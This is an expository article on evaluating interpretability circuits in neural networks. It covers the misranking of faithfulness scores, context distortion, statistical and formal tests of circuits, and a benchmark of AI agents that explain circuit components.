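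These figures depend on Q being the right standard. Q comes from resampling, so the 53.4 per cent partly measures how much the results from resampling and zeros differ, and the fault could lie with resampling. Resampling is easier to trust because it uses values that the network actually produces, and Q fell, as it should, when the edits destroyed more of the known circuits. But Q also needs a baseline. One InterpBench network returns the last symbol of a sequence and fills the other places with zeros, so a circuit that always output zero would agree with it in about eight places out of nine, or 89 per cent. Circuits with three-quarters of their connections replaced still averaged 90 per cent on this task.

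### Misranking among the outputs of search methods

Geng and colleagues next compared circuits that search methods had found. They ran four methods 30 times on each task: ACDC, attribution patching, its averaged version, and a form of subnetwork probing that selects connections. They made every circuit the same size as the known or published one. Even with resampling for both measures, F misranked a substantial share of pairs of circuits in the pretrained models.

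| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Connection-level probing | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Averaged attribution patching | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

Changing the score's formula did not help much. Across the four methods, KL misranked 18.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 16.4 per cent for logit differences and 17.6 per cent for probability differences.

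But the losses are small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sources of replacement values, so in a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1 point is three answers out of 300. A different choice of prompts could reverse many pairs this close. The rates for search methods therefore suggest mainly that F cannot separate good circuits from slightly better ones, and are weaker evidence that it regularly chooses bad ones. Some errors were larger among the edited circuits. Under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in the pretrained models differed by at least 5 points, and with zeros 10,607 of 16,234 did.

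Some reversals in ranking follow from the scores' definitions alone. Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 51 per cent and "no" 49. One circuit gives "yes" 49 per cent and "no" 51, and another gives "yes" 90 and "no" 10. The first is much closer to the network by KL divergence (0.0008 against 0.49), but only the second keeps the network's answer. The first circuit would therefore score better on F, and the second on Q.

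### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues propose another cause, which they call context distortion. A circuit's parts still receive signals from outside the circuit, and replacing those signals can change what the parts compute.

In an invented example, a network answers "yes" when its output is positive. An outside part supplies the value 10 on every prompt. A unit adds this 10 to its own signal s and applies a ReLU. A later part then subtracts 10, so the output is ReLU(s + 10) − 10, which equals s as long as s is above −10. Circuit A keeps everything except the outside part. Circuit B is a crude circuit of the same size that always outputs 1.

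| | Whole network | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3, resampling | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| s = −3, resampling | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| s = 3, zeros | 3 | −7 | 1 |
| s = −3, zeros | −3 | −10 | 1 |

Under resampling, the outside value is still 10, because it is 10 on every prompt, and circuit A matches the network exactly. Replacing that value with zero removes something circuit A needs, so it always answers "no". Its outputs are then further from the network's than circuit B's are, so a score based on distance would rank circuit B higher even though it ignores the question. Resampling can cause the same error if the outside value differs between prompts, because the circuit then receives a value from another prompt.

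To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs of circuits that F had ranked in the wrong order on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least half a point. Each pair consisted of two found circuits, or one found circuit and one known or published circuit. They restored some of the outside signals to the values the whole network produces on the same prompt, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected F's ranking on both sets of prompts, including 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough, typically one group of 17 connections.

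This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher, because neither circuit changed. It is weaker evidence about how much of the misranking they cause. With 50 attempts, some selections might reverse a close ranking by chance, although the check on a second set of prompts makes that less likely. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it turns a right ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals may carry information about the answer that the circuit could not compute by itself, so a score computed with restored signals can't simply replace the usual one.

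### Different circuits, same mechanism

If many circuits score about equally well, two searches may return different ones even when the network has only one way of doing the task. In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a simple copying task, in which a model that has read A B C D and later A B C must continue with D. The study varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

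The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. The researchers call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

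To check that their tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. The tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules. A tester should therefore run each circuit on the other condition's inputs before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

The researchers also found that a common way of running a circuit raises its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Testers often keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, instead of only the selected connections. Geng and colleagues had to do the same for InterpBench, whose circuits specify parts, and one circuit grew from 30 listed connections to 587.

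In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), Sheng and Fu showed that the method of comparison matters too. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. For example, given proofs of p and q, the model must produce the step that proves "p and q". Sheng and Fu then compared an ordinary network with a sparse one, in which three-quarters of the weights were zero.

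Sheng and Fu listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each network, and the two lists overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. If a hundred heads tie and the rule takes the lowest-numbered ones, two unrelated networks will appear to share heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Groups of connections also had low overlap, sometimes close to that of random selections.

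Some proofs combine two rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from p and q. The circuits for these proofs contained components that the single-rule circuits lacked. Removing those components from a sparse network lowered its accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs, so the evidence for this result goes beyond circuit overlap.

### Statistical tests for circuits

A faithfulness score has no natural threshold for judging a circuit good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) instead uses three statistical tests of what an ideal circuit should do.

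The equivalence test compares the circuit with the whole network on each example. Neither should outperform the other on much more than half of the examples. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is still statistically related to the whole network's performance. The two should be unrelated if the circuit alone is responsible for the network's performance on the task. The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit, which they assume are useless, and measure how much removing a connection from one of them affects performance. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no larger effect.

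| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled by Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests, so the failures of the others are informative. A pass is less informative. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is ideal, and it is rejected only on strong evidence, so a circuit can pass because the tester used too few examples. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit does better than the network but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse fails, while one that is much better on half the examples and much worse on the other half passes.

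A circuit that fails all three tests can still have value. Shi and colleagues found that the published circuits were far from random selections, and that two of them could lose 20 per cent of their connections with little effect. They also propose a looser test, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful than most random circuits. This test ranks circuits by faithfulness, so misranking could affect it too.

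### Circuits with guarantees

Statistical tests cover only the inputs and replacement values that the tester samples. In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a region. For a circuit C, a network G and an example x, the first guarantee is

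‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z within ε of x,

with everything outside the circuit fixed at chosen values. The software normally checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues joined a copy of the circuit to the full network and asked it to bound the difference between their outputs.

The second guarantee requires the circuit to agree with the network on x whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, as long as some input in the region produces those values. This addresses context distortion more directly than trying a few replacement values does. It could also reject a circuit that performs the task correctly but depends on a supporting signal from elsewhere.

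Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. In their example, a network combines the outputs of six parts by XOR. For inputs x₁ and x₂, the first part outputs x₂, the second and third output x₁, the fourth and fifth output x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth always outputs 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network always outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
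|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one part is essential | parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks the circuit | parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | part 1 |

Part 1 reads x₂ directly, while parts 2 and 4 recover it by combining two values. Both circuits are correct on every input and neither contains an unnecessary part, even though their procedures differ. So even a proof of agreement and subset-minimality does not identify a single algorithm.

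The experiments used standard vision networks from verification research. On these networks, tiny changes to the input were enough to make the circuits found by existing search methods disagree with the full network. The guarantees cover only the regions around chosen examples, so they don't extend to new kinds of input, where a shortcut would usually fail. The earlier proofs for group multiplication covered every possible input, but only for a small group.

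### Agents that explain circuits

All these tests check whether a researcher has found the right parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. With known circuits, researchers can also check whether an explanation of a part's function is right, because the original program specifies what each part should compute.

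*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) uses 84 InterpBench circuits to test whether AI agents can explain circuits whose location is already known. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 163 components. For each component, an agent examines the activations, proposes a role, writes code to test that role by intervention, and tries again if the test refutes it. The agent then gives the component one of five labels and describes its function. In the frac_prevs network, for example, the first MLP should be labeled "indicator" and the attention head "aggregator". Finally, the agent describes the whole task.

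| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent might get 64 per cent of the labels right without running any experiment. The benchmark has 43 attention components, the same as the number of aggregators (32) and routers (11) combined. It has 120 MLPs, the same as the number of mappers (72), combiners (33) and indicators (15) combined. The labels therefore appear to follow the type of component. If so, an agent that called every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would get 104 of the 163 right. The scores for task descriptions have a similar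 weakness, because the agents also see example inputs and outputs and might work out the task from those alone.

The component descriptions are harder to guess, and even the best agents scored below 0.6. Two language models scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. On a sample, these scores agreed well with human judges' scores. The three stronger agents usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. They failed more often at the next stage, when their plans for testing a role were incomplete, their code didn't run, or they left a proposal unresolved.

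Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers, which Mamidanna and colleagues had described in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the 10 components correctly. GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 in part. This circuit had no program to check the answers against, only a published interpretation, which may be incomplete and might have been in the agents' training data.
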